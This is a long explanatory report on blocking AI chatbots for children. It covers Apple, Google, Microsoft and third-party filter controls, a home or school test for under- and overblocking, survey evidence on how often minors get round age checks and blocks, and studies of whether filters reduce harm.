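Siri may now be the hardest AI to block on an iPhone. iOS 27 turned it into a chatbot, and Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes three ways to reach it: a separate app, the side button, and a search box that opens with a swipe. Klosowski (2026) explains in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that Apple has merged Siri with the phone's search tool, so even searching for a contact invokes Siri. Hiding the Siri app might therefore leave the other two routes open. Not every child has the new Siri, which during the public beta required an iPhone 15 Pro or later, worked only in English, and was unavailable in the EU and China.

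Apple's switches for its AI features are more detailed than its website controls. Apple's iPhone guide, written for an earlier version of iOS, lists separate switches for writing tools, image creation and the built-in link to ChatGPT. Apple's *Change Intelligence & Siri settings in Screen Time on Mac* lists another for automatic answers to maths problems, which may matter more to a teacher than the chatbot. In iOS 27 the restrictions menu has a heading for Siri, according to iPhone Life's *New iPhone & iPad Parental Control*. After changing the Siri setting, a parent should try all three ways of reaching Siri on the child's phone.

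### Google, Microsoft and the filter companies

Google's Family Link, the parental control system for Android devices and Chromebooks, gives parents three web settings: allow all sites except those they have blocked, try to block explicit sites, or allow only approved sites. According to Starry Hope, most families choose the second setting, which lets ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI load, because Google designed it to block sexual and violent content.

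A parent can switch off Gemini, Google's own chatbot, in Family Link. For a child under 13, it stays off until a parent switches it on. This switch does not turn off any other company's chatbot.

Microsoft's Family Safety can block apps and websites on Windows. Its web filter has traditionally worked only in Edge, Microsoft's browser, so Family Safety blocks other common browsers. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, has a website and an app, and it also appears inside Edge and office programs such as Word. A parent who blocks the website still has to check the app, Edge and each office program separately.

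Families can add another company's product. Starry Hope, which says it has no commercial ties to filter vendors, compared several in July 2026:

| Product | What it can do about AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy, a paid filter on the device | Block an AI category in apps and browsers | The coverage is the company's own claim |
| Bark, a paid monitoring service | Alert parents through a Chrome extension; block through a separate home network device | The extension does not block |
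| NextDNS, a domain name filter | Block any domain the parent enters, for every device on the home network | Works only on networks where the parent has set it up |
| Cloudflare's family filter | Nothing specific to AI | No AI category and no custom list |

The free version of NextDNS also stops filtering after 300,000 lookups in a month and doesn't start again until the next month. The internet keeps working, so a parent in a busy household could easily miss that a block that worked early in the month has stopped.

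Schools usually have more control than parents, because they manage the devices and can choose what pupils install, but they don't always know what their filter is doing. In November 2025 pupils at Frederick High School in Colorado found that Securly, the district's filter, had blocked ChatGPT on their iPads. The district's help desk told the Frederick Lantern, the student newspaper, that it hadn't blocked the site. Securly's lookup tool also listed ChatGPT as allowed for students. But every member of the news staff got the block page when they tried to open it on the school network.

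The paper guessed that a change in ChatGPT's account features had set off a privacy review, but the district had not explained the block by the time of publication. Google Gemini and SchoolAI, which the district supports, stayed open throughout. Anyone testing a filter should use a pupil's device, because the administrator's screen may be wrong.

### The control that judges the picture

Unlike all these blocks, Apple's Communication Safety checks content regardless of which service it came from. It is on by default for users under 18. When someone sends a child a picture in Messages, a program on the phone checks it for nudity. If it detects any, the phone blurs the picture and warns the child. The program also checks pictures the child is about to send and FaceTime video calls. In iOS 27 Apple extended the feature to gore and violence.

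The phone scores the picture after decrypting the message, so encryption doesn't prevent the check and the picture doesn't have to go to Apple. The check works the same way whether a classmate took the picture or an image generator made it. The child can still choose to view the picture after the warnings, according to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27* (2026), so for nudity the feature is closer to a warning than a block.

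Apple lets other developers build its detection of explicit images into their apps, but a companion chatbot app has it only if the developer adds it. The feature checks only images and video, so it would not detect sexual role-play or self-harm advice in text. Apple gave no error rates in its announcement. A parent can safely test for false alarms by sending the child's phone harmless pictures that might confuse the program, such as classical sculpture, beach photographs and medical diagrams. Testing whether the program misses explicit images requires using such images and should be done in a laboratory.

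### A test for a home or school

The laboratory tests described earlier give no error rate for AI blocking, but a parent or school can get a rough figure in an afternoon:

1. Write down what the block should stop. "All chatbots" and "all AI, including answers in search results" need different tests.
2. Make a dated list of AI to block. Enter each route separately, so that ChatGPT's app and website count as two. Include small reseller apps, AI features inside permitted products, the built-in assistant and any model that runs offline.
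3. Make a second list of lawful material that must stay open, such as an encyclopedia article on neural networks, news about chatbots, a programming course and a charity's advice on AI companions. Add ordinary uses of products that contain AI, such as a plain web search or a shared document.
4. Test on the child's own device and account, at home and on any other network the child uses. Ask each AI a harmless question. If it answers, count a miss, whatever the settings screen shows.
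5. Calculate underblocking from the first list and overblocking from the second. Report them separately.
6. Repeat the whole test every three months, and do a short check after each update to the operating system. Anyone using the free version of NextDNS should do one check late in the month.

The tester should use the device in the ordinary way and not try to get round the block, since circumvention needs its own measurement.

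Suppose a school tests its tablets in September, with 60 routes to AI it wants to block and 50 lawful items it wants to keep open. It then tries a stricter setup that also blocks one search engine and one office suite, because both contain AI. All the numbers are invented.

| What the school tried | Number tested | Errors, original setup | Errors, stricter setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known chatbots | 20 | 1 | 1 |
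| Small apps and sites that resell a model | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| AI features inside permitted products | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Built-in assistant | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Models that run offline | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Underblocking** | **60** | **22 (37%)** | **14 (23%)** |
| Pages about AI | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary searches and documents | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| **Overblocking** | **50** | **5 (10%)** | **17 (34%)** |

A school that tested only well-known chatbots would have reported 5% underblocking and missed most of the problem. Even the 5% is uncertain, because if the 20 routes were a random sample, one miss would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 25%.

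The stricter setup blocks eight more AI features but also wrongly blocks 12 more ordinary searches and documents. Whether this is worth it depends on what the school wrote down in step 1. If the school was mainly worried about companion chatbots, it has lost a search engine for almost no benefit.

The 37% figure is also based on every route being equally likely, but pupils will use some routes more than others. If 70% of their attempts go to well-known chatbots, 20% to features inside permitted products and 10% to resellers, the original setup would let through 23.5% of attempts (0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). The stricter setup would let through about 13%. Both estimates are probably too low, because pupils who find the well-known chatbots blocked may switch to tools that still work.

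In December the school returns to the original setup and retests the same 60 routes. 25 get through, up from 22, because one service has changed its address and an update has added two AI features. The school also tests 15 services that launched after September, and nine get through. Underblocking is therefore 42% on the old list and 60% on the new services, a difference that the combined figure of 45% would hide. The school can repair the old list by adding the new address and switching off the new features. If new services keep getting through at that rate, it needs a faster filter company or an approved list.

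## Estimating how many minors get round a block

The home and school test described above measures a block that is switched on, on a device the child uses. It can't show how often children reach AI some other way. Surveys tend to lump the other ways together as "bypassing", but if a parent wants to keep a 14-year-old off a companion chatbot, four different things can go wrong:

- Nobody switches the control on.
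- The child uses another device, or somebody else's account.
- The child defeats the control, for example by giving a false age.
- The child moves to a chatbot that the control doesn't cover (displacement).

A stricter filter doesn't help when the control is off or when a child uses a friend's phone. The four rates cannot be added together, because one child may get round a block in several of these ways in the same week.

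Most of the evidence is about age checks run by the operators of pornography sites and social media, not AI blocks on a device. A minor can pass a weak age check just by entering a false date of birth, while a well-managed school tablet is harder to get round. The rates are therefore at best a rough guide to AI blocking.

### Controls that nobody switched on

In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, 47% of parents used screen-time controls on smartphones, 46% used controls on desktop computers and 35% used them on game consoles. At most about a third, therefore, used controls on all three types of device. On Discord and Snapchat, under 1% of minors had parental monitoring.

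The Discord and Snapchat figure comes from the companies. According to the California State Assembly, fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had supervision switched on at the end of 2022. A parent can truthfully report using controls even when hardly any of the child's apps have them switched on.

Even the 47% probably overstates how many parents block AI, since a parent who only sets a bedtime for the phone is using screen-time controls without blocking any chatbots. Setting up more controls takes work. The psychologist Jean Twenge called configuring them on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration", and teenagers in one study that the Assembly cites used 40 apps on average.

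Most parents in Britain say they try to limit what their children do online. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 and most of their parents in May 2026. Among parents of 11- and 12-year-olds, 2% said they did not try to limit what their child did online, compared with 6% for ages 13 to 15 and 22% for ages 16 and 17.

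### What the evasion surveys asked

The best-known figure for American schools comes from a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in which three-quarters of teachers said students use workarounds to reach an unfiltered internet. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes the survey. The figure is the share of teachers who report workarounds, not the share of students who use them. If each teacher had 100 students and knew about every one who used a workaround, three-quarters of teachers would say yes even if only about 1.4% of students did it. Teachers don't see everything, so the true share of students could be far higher.

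The Markup also interviewed a 15-year-old who does her homework on her own laptop, away from the school Wi-Fi, because the filter blocks her research. She gets round the block without defeating the filter, and the filter has no record of it.

BMG Research's survey data on children allow a rough estimate. Some children use a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a connection and can make it appear to come from another country. Of the VPN users, 27% wanted to reach particular sites or apps, and 40% of those said a school or home network had blocked those sites or apps. This group is about 3% of all children, a figure that leaves out every other way of getting round a network filter.

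The share of children who say they have got round an age check ranges from 5% to 39%, mostly because the questions differ. The 39% comes from the BMG Research survey and covers children who had ever got round an age check, including a tick box or a request for a birth date. Another 14% had tried and failed. Most who succeeded had pretended to be someone older.

The 5% comes from a survey of children's media use by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, cited in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Interviewers asked 13- to 17-year-olds whether they knew how to get around age checks, giving card details, photo ID and face scans as examples. 16% said they knew how, and 5% said they had done it in the past 12 months. Ofcom also has a 5% figure from a different survey, and the two are easy to confuse.

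| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–17 (BMG Research) | Ever got round any age check, including a tick box | 39% |
| The same children | Ever got round one with settings or tools that change their apparent country | 10% |
| Teenagers aged 13–17 (Ofcom) | Got round a strong age check in the past 12 months | 5% |
| Children aged 11–17 (Ofcom) | Used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people | 5% |

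Ofcom warns that both of its figures may be too low, because children may not want to admit this to a researcher. The 39% figure is more relevant to an AI service that only asks for a birth date. The lower figures are probably closer to the rate for a well-configured block on a device, though none of these questions was about such a block.

### Britain's VPN surge

In July 2025, Britain began requiring strong age checks on pornography sites and on some other services with content harmful to children. VPN use jumped immediately, and people disagreed about how much of the increase came from children.

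VPN companies' sign-up figures can't show how many minors get round a block. A sign-up count covers one company's new accounts and doesn't show how old the users are, why they joined or whether they ever came back. Adults who didn't want to scan their faces also had a reason to sign up. A huge percentage rise may start from a small base.

Regulators' figures are better, but they depend on who supplies the data. Ofcom first reported that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to 900,000 by November. It had bought that data from Apptopia, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. In 2026 Ofcom switched to Similarweb, whose estimates show 1.2 million daily users before the checks and a lasting rise to 2.2 million, so it isn't certain that the surge faded. Ofcom says it cannot work out the children's share from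 this data.

Surveys of children give a partial answer. Childnet, an online-safety charity, found that 23% of young VPN users had started in the last three months, against 21% who had started a year ago. Cawthorne (2025), in *New research from Childnet shows that the 'surge' in VPN use*, argued that children did not cause the surge in VPN use. According to Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025), young people used them mainly for safety, for privacy and to watch content from other countries.

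The evidence is too weak to support that argument. In Childnet's survey, 21% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a VPN, and roughly 5% of all children had started within about three months. These new users could have made up a fair part of the surge. In the BMG Research survey, 54% of the children who had used a VPN started within the past 12 months and 23% in the year before that. Children take up VPNs as they get older, which explains some of this gap.

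The VPN Trust Initiative (2026), an industry group, commissioned a YouGov poll and reported that 87% of children using a paid VPN said a parent or carer paid for it. This figure excludes free VPNs. In BMG Research's survey, 36% of current users had a free VPN, as did 64% of children who had set up a VPN themselves. The industry's figure therefore misses many of the children most likely to be acting alone.

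Estimates of how many children use VPNs at all also vary widely. Internet Matters, another online-safety organisation, found that 10% of boys and 5% of girls had used one, while BMG Research found that 26% of all children had. Ofcom's figure of 77% covers only 16- and 17-year-olds who had looked at pornography online.

Tracking software doesn't rely on what children will admit. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 who had agreed to take part. In a 28-day period, 54 of them (8%) opened a pornography site. About half of the 54 opened only sites with age checks, and 26 opened sites without any.

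Five of the children had also visited such sites in an earlier round of tracking. Their visits to one large site fell from 122 to eight after it introduced age checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. Five children are too few to give a rate. The study may also have missed some evasion, because switching on a personal VPN on an iPhone turns the tracker off.

### Australia's under-16 rule

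Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. That number is a poor measure of how many children lost access, because one child can hold several accounts, open a new one or watch without logging in.

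eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, before the rule took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none, and roughly three-quarters of those still used at least one of the platforms.

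The researchers asked the children who still had an account why they had kept it. Children could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed them as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| A parent helped them get round the rule | 10.9% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

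Children most often got through because the platform had not applied a control. Only about 3% of all the children surveyed used a VPN. That share could rise if platforms start checking properly, since most children haven't yet needed a workaround.

Other surveys also found that most children kept their access. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15 and found that more than 60% of those who had accounts before the rule could still get into at least one (Fortune, 2026). According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, only 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying in March and April 2026. In a follow-up survey in June, the overall compliance rate was 6%.

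*Why Bans Fail* (2026), an ECONtribute policy brief, reports that most banned teenagers had not had an account removed. Teenagers whose accounts still work don't have to bypass anything, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the Max Planck Society's account of the same research, which describes the teenagers as "knowingly and wilfully" bypassing the ban.

In *Why Bans Fail*, the source of these compliance rates, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) argue that an easily evaded ban may work only once enough of a teenager's peers comply. Most teenagers who kept using the banned platforms gave social reasons, such as friends who were still there. Teenagers don't use a homework chatbot to see their friends, so a block on one may be easier to keep to. That may not hold for a companion chatbot, which a child may think of as a friend.

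### Measuring displacement

When a child loses access to one service and starts using another more, the block may not be the cause. To measure displacement, a researcher has to estimate how much the block reduced time on the blocked service and how much of that time moved to alternatives. This requires usage data from before and after the block, a comparison group without the block, and a list of alternatives that includes obscure ones.

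Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, came closest to this. They used browsing records from about 550,000 American internet users to study state laws that led some large pornography sites to shut out whole states. Because the laws took effect at different times, they could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites before the laws:

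- 50 hours stayed on sites that ignored the law.
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites without restrictions.
- 10 hours disappeared.

The restricted sites therefore lost 20 of their 50 hours, and half of the lost time went to other sites, a displacement rate of 50%. The overall 10% fall alone does not show how much of the failure came from sites that never applied the control. The panel contained only adults, though Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to teenagers.

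Measured in hours, VPN use after age verification laws was three times as large as the move to other sites, but search data can suggest the reverse. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Age verification and public adaptation* reports that searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by 48.1%, while searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

The evidence on children is mostly self-reported. In BMG Research's survey, 53% of children had at some time picked a website, app or game because it had no age check or a weak one. Those who wanted no check most often chose online games. Some of these services may never have needed an age check, so the 53% may overstate how many children moved to riskier services.

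In Australia, the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% between two rounds of an eSafety survey, and more children used Pinterest and Reddit. They may not have been switching from social media, since they reported using it as often as before. The survey had no comparison group, and the rounds fell at different times of the school year. The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots. This is some evidence that a social media rule doesn't push children towards AI, but it can't show where they would go if a parent blocked ChatGPT.

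### Casual and determined use

Supporters of blocking can reply that a block doesn't have to stop a determined 16-year-old to be worth having. It may still protect younger children, and older ones who would only have come across the service by chance. The BMG Research survey partly supports this for younger children:

| | Ages 11–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had got round an age check | 28% | 43% | 43% |
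| Had used a VPN in the past three months | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| Had got round a check without the parent knowing | 8% | 16% | 18% |

The youngest group is less likely to get round a check, but 28% is still high. Many of these children may not be especially determined, since 71% of those who had pretended to be someone older found it easy. A control deters casual users only if getting round it takes some effort.

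How much a block can help by preventing accidental exposure depends on the type of content. Of the children who had recently seen violent content, 66% had most recently come across it while scrolling and 8% had searched for it. For self-harm content, the figures were 57% and 13%. Children were more likely to have searched for explicit sexual content (25%), though 40% had come across it while scrolling.

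A chatbot has no feed to scroll, and a child usually has to open it and type something. Accidental use is more likely when an assistant appears in a search engine or a game advertises a companion app. Blocking those routes makes sense for a nine-year-old. Blocking also keeps a child who would open a chatbot for homework from getting a harmful answer they didn't ask for.

The argument is weakest where a few children account for most of the use. In Ofcom's tracking study, a tenth of the children who visited pornography sites accounted for 78% of the time spent there. A block that deterred everyone except this group would remove only 22% of that time. Use of companion chatbots may be similarly concentrated, and a teenager who depends on one has a strong reason to look for a way round a block.

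Dating apps show that a weak control can have little effect on older teenagers. In May 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three largest apps. In December, after age checks began, the share was still 12%. The samples were small (193 and 118), and Ofcom judged that the checks needed improvement.

### Measuring leakage openly

A school can measure how many devices lack a working block without reading anyone's browsing history. If it has issued 240 tablets and the block is active on 216, one in ten is unblocked.

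For the other leaks, it can give pupils an anonymous questionnaire. The questions should cover what happened but not how, so that they don't teach anyone a method. BMG Research asked about "settings or tools" that change a child's apparent location and avoided naming VPNs to children who hadn't mentioned them. Repeating that nobody will share individual answers also helps. In that survey, 4% of the children said they had used such tools after earlier not reporting VPN use, and BMG Research thinks such a reminder may be why.

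In a hypothetical school survey, 200 pupils reply, and 80 of them used a chatbot in the past month even though the school meant to block it. The school asks those 80 about the last time they did so.

| What happened the last time | Pupils |
|---|---|
| The block was off or not working | 10 |
| They used another device or someone else's account | 44 |
| They got past the block | 8 |
| They used a chatbot the school had not blocked | 18 |

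Asking about one occasion puts each pupil in a single row, so no one is counted twice. Here, a stricter filter could affect at most 26 of the 80 pupils. Most of the others used another device, probably a phone at home, and the school has to decide whether it meant to prevent that.

Pupils who don't trust the school to keep their answers private can be asked whether they have used a blocked chatbot through a method called randomised response. Each pupil tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether that pupil used a blocked chatbot. If *p* is the true share of pupils who used one and *Y* is the share who answer "yes", then *Y* = ½ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*Y* − 1. If 140 of 200 pupils answer "yes", *Y* is 70% and the estimate is 40%. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about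 13 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a direct question.

To estimate displacement, the school should ask the same questions before the block begins. It could also introduce the block one year group at a time, which would give it a comparison group for a few months.

A parent can't calculate a rate from one child, but can count the devices the child can use and check with the child which of them have the block. Guessing is unreliable. In the BMG Research survey, 25% of parents said their child had got round an age check, while 39% of children said they had done so. In Australia, among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the rule began. A parent who has just installed a block should therefore ask the child from time to time whether they have got round it, and make clear that they won't lose the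 phone for answering honestly.

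## Checking whether filtering reduces harm to children

A filter that does well in laboratory tests may still make no difference to a child who uses another device or would not have seen the blocked pages anyway. Even a good filter on the device children use can leave most of them exposed if they encounter the material often. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of pornographic pages, and a teenager would otherwise come across 20 of them in a year. If each page has the same independent chance of getting through, the filter has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of stopping all 20, so about 88% of such teenagers would still see pornography at least once. A survey that asked whether they had seen any that year would show only a small benefit, although the filter had blocked 90% of what they would have seen.

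Most studies of filters have counted only exposure, which does not always cause harm. Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2003) surveyed young American internet users and found that most of those who had come across sexual material unwillingly had no negative reaction, but a quarter were very or extremely upset. A filter could therefore reduce exposure mainly among children who would not have been upset by it.

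### How many homes must filter to protect one child

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), by the Oxford researchers Przybylski and Nash, is the best-known test of what filters do for children. They started with a 2010 survey of families in 25 European countries, which gave them usable answers from 13,176 caregiver-child pairs. Interviewers asked the parents whether they used parental controls or other ways of blocking or filtering websites. The children, aged 11 to 16, filled in a paper questionnaire about what they had seen online in the past year and sealed it in an envelope.

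Przybylski and Nash then ran their own survey of 1,004 pairs in Britain, with children aged 14 or 15, and asked about the past six months. They preregistered this one, which means they published their prediction and analysis plan before collecting the data.

| Images or video seen online | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Homes per child protected | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
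| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 36% | 32% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 20% | 23% |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 39% | 39% |

The fourth column gives the number needed to filter, which is how many households must use a filter for one more child to avoid exposure. Przybylski and Nash adapted it from medicine, where doctors calculate how many patients they must treat for one more to benefit. It is 1 divided by the difference in exposure rates between children with and without filters. In Europe, 23.16% of children without filters (2,240 of 9,671) had seen some kind of sexual material, compared with 16.49% of children with them (505 of 3,063). The difference is 6.67 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.0667 is 15. Allowing for sampling error, the true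 figure could be from 12 to 20. For individual kinds of material, the number needed to filter ranged from 17 to 77.

If filters caused the whole difference in exposure between homes with and without them, about 77 children in 100 filtered homes would have seen nothing even without a filter, 16 saw something despite it, and seven avoided exposure because of it.

Przybylski and Nash had hoped that filtering fewer than 10 households would protect one child, but that target is harder to reach when few children see the material. Only 3.7% of unfiltered European children had seen violent pornography, so even a perfect filter would have needed to be in 27 households to protect one child from it. Filtered children were 35% less likely to have seen violent pornography and 29% less likely to have seen sexual material of any kind, even though protecting one child took 77 households for violent pornography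 and only 15 for any sexual material.

*Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, said that more than 99.5% of whether a young person saw sexual material had to do with factors other than filtering. This figure comes from the same European data as the 29% reduction, although it makes filters sound useless. A parent would probably find the 29% more informative, if filters really caused the reduction.

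In Britain, 39% of children in both filtered and unfiltered homes had encountered sexual material of some kind, and those in filtered homes were about twice as likely to report encountering violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash concluded from the more rigorous of their two studies that filters were "entirely ineffective".

That claim is too strong. With about 940 usable answers on exposure of any kind, the British comparison has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. It can rule out a ten-point reduction, which a number needed to filter of 10 would require, but not a reduction of three or four points.

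The result for violent pornography is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but it is hard to see how a filter would double a child's exposure. Some parents may instead have turned the filter on after finding out what their child had been watching.

### Bad experiences other than pornography

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017) came closer to measuring harm. It used Ofcom's 2015 interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a caregiver of each. The children said whether any of seven unpleasant things had happened to them online in the past year, such as seeing sexual content that made them uncomfortable, being contacted by a stranger or being cheated out of money.

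At least one of these had happened to 24 of 108 children in filtered homes (22%) and 38 of 264 in unfiltered homes (14%). The researchers called the evidence on this combined measure equivocal, but concluded overall that there was "convincing evidence" that filters did not work in their sample.

A filter on the home broadband connection was unlikely to prevent most of the seven experiences. It can't stop someone from stealing a password or a stranger from sending a friend request. It should have the most effect on uncomfortable sexual content, but only ten children in the comparison reported any, five in each group. The study is better evidence that web filters don't address many online problems than that they fail to block the content they are meant to block. An AI block would have the same limit if a child's main trouble online was with classmates.

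### Older surveys that favoured filters

American surveys from before smartphones were more encouraging. Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak's 2003 paper linked filtering software to a modest reduction in unwanted exposure, though it called the software "far from foolproof". Przybylski and Nash's 2017 paper cites it as finding no correlation, which contradicts the 2003 paper's abstract.

*Unwanted and Wanted Exposure to Online Pornography in a National Sample* (Wolak, Mitchell and Finkelhor, 2007) used a 2005 telephone survey of 1,500 internet users aged 10 to 17. Those with filters were less likely to have come across pornography unwillingly and less likely to have looked for it. HealthDay reported in *4 in 10 Kids See Adult Material Online* that they were 40% less likely to have looked for it. Children who went online at friends' homes, where a filter on the family computer would not have applied,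 were more likely to have seen pornography on purpose.

Ybarra, Finkelhor and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between blocking, monitoring, and filtering software on the home computer*, also found less unwanted exposure in homes with the software. But their paper also used data from 2005, and the 2007 paper's three authors all worked on it, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Finkelhor said that exposure with the software was "far from zero", according to Newswise's *Filtering and Blocking Software Reduces Exposure of Youth to Unwanted Explicit Content*.

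A 2023 evidence review by academics in Britain and the United States covered 40 studies of parental controls, of which 30 reported some outcome for families. Benefits appeared in 17 of the 30, no change in 12, lost opportunities for children in six and adverse effects, such as family conflict, in eight. Some studies fell into more than one category, including the 2018 Oxford study, which counts as both a benefit and a null result. The reviewers found the benefits generally small, and 20 of the 30 studies were surveys that could not establish cause.

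The review's most important finding was that almost no research had measured children's online experiences before and after a family began using controls. The one exception, a randomised trial in Chile, reported no effect. The California State Assembly was still quoting the review's finding about the lack of research to lawmakers in March 2026.

### The trial in Chile

Gallego, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2020), in *Parental Monitoring and Children's Internet Use*, studied 7,707 families whose children had received a free computer and a year of internet access from the government. The researchers randomly assigned the families to four groups and sent each family a weekly text message for 14 weeks. One group's texts reported how much data the child had used, another's offered help installing the parental controls in Windows 8, and a third group's did both. The control group got only a general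 reminder that the child should make good use of the computer.

Telling parents how much data the child had used cut internet use by 6% to 10%. Offering help with the controls had no significant effect, but this result is hard to interpret because only about 15% of the families offered help accepted it. If installing the controls had reduced a child's internet use by 20%, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 3%. Gallego and colleagues therefore also looked at the 564 families who installed the software, and found that internet use did not drop in the days that followed.

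The trial measured how much data children used, not what they looked at. A filter that blocked all pornography could have left total data use unchanged, because a child who can't open one site will usually open another. The trial does show that offering parents a free control and a helpline isn't enough to get most of them to use the control.

### What could be distorting the comparisons

Apart from the trial in Chile, this evidence mostly compares families who chose to filter with families who didn't, and these families also differ in other ways.

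Age is the easiest difference between filtered and unfiltered children to check. In the European data, 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds. Over the same ages, the share of children who had seen sexual material rose from 7.5% to 35.4%. Przybylski and Nash did not adjust for age. If filters had no effect and the sample had equal numbers of children at each age, the share who had seen sexual material would still be about three points lower among filtered children because they were younger. Subtracting that would leave less than four of the original 6.67 points, and the number needed to filter would rise from 15 to about 28.

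Parenting could account for some of the rest. In the studies that the 2023 review covered, stricter parents were more likely to use controls. *Parental Competence and Pornography Use among Hispanic Adolescents* (2024) found that boys with more demanding parents had 34% lower odds of using pornography, and boys with warmer parents had 36% lower odds. American researchers found associations of about the same size for filters. Researchers who don't measure parenting may therefore attribute its effect to filters.

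Worried parents could bias the results in the other direction. Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak (2005), in *Protecting youth online*, found that highly concerned parents were more likely to adopt filtering software. Some of them may have been responding to a real problem. In one Spanish survey in the 2023 review, nearly half of parents of young children said they would start using filters if their child was cyberbullied. When parents install a filter because something has gone wrong, filtered homes will have more children who already had problems, and the filter will look harmful.

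Parents also make mistakes about their own settings. In the 2017 study, 24% did not know whether they had a home network filter. If one parent in five in each group gave the wrong answer, and the mistakes were unrelated to what the child had seen, a true difference of ten points would appear as six points.

Some children will hide what they have seen from an interviewer, even if their parents have left the room, as Przybylski and Nash asked parents in Britain to do. Children could also answer yes to the question about nudity because they saw a health page or a film scene, which a filter may have been right to allow.

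The British survey asked about filters supplied by broadband and mobile companies, so its null result provides very little evidence about software on the child's own phone or tablet. The European survey included such software but grouped it with every other kind of control. Neither survey checked whether a filter was running.

Home filters most likely reduced the number of children who saw pornography slightly, at least before most children had smartphones. There is no good evidence that the effect was large, and hardly any evidence about whether filters made children better off.

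### Trials since 2024

Researchers have begun to run more experiments on children's technology use, but most haven't tested filtering. In a Danish trial of 89 families, about half limited nearly all leisure screen use for two weeks, and their children's behaviour improved, according to Scimex's *A break from screens may work wonders for kids' mental health*. The trial can't show what would happen if a parent blocked only one kind of content or one service.

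In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), children signed up to a mock social media platform, and 69% kept the setting that reduced harmful content when it was already selected. This result is useful for designing teen accounts, but the trial measured what children chose, not what happened to them afterwards. A trial listed by the AEA RCT Registry (2026) is even further from measuring harm, since its main outcomes include parents' intentions to use control apps.

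A British government pilot in May 2026 put restrictions on teenagers' phones. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), the research company Savanta interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents before and after a month in which some of the teenagers limited each social media app to 15 minutes a day, lost access overnight or deleted the apps. Many said they slept and concentrated better. Some felt cut off from their friends, and others switched to a laptop or an old phone. Savanta warned against treating the results as proof that the restrictions caused these changes, because families could move to a different restriction if theirs was too hard and the results relied on what they told interviewers. The restricted apps did not include AI chatbots.

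Stronger evidence on social media should arrive in 2027. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a trial in Bradford that aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 and randomly assign whole school year groups. In half of the year groups, an app will limit social media to an hour a day and shut it off at night for six weeks. In the others, the same app will only record use. The main outcome is anxiety. The trial tests time limits, not filtering, but the same design would work very well for testing AI blocking.

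### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measured what happens to a child when a parent blocks a chatbot. The pornography results can't be used to estimate the size of that effect, but some of the reasoning still applies.

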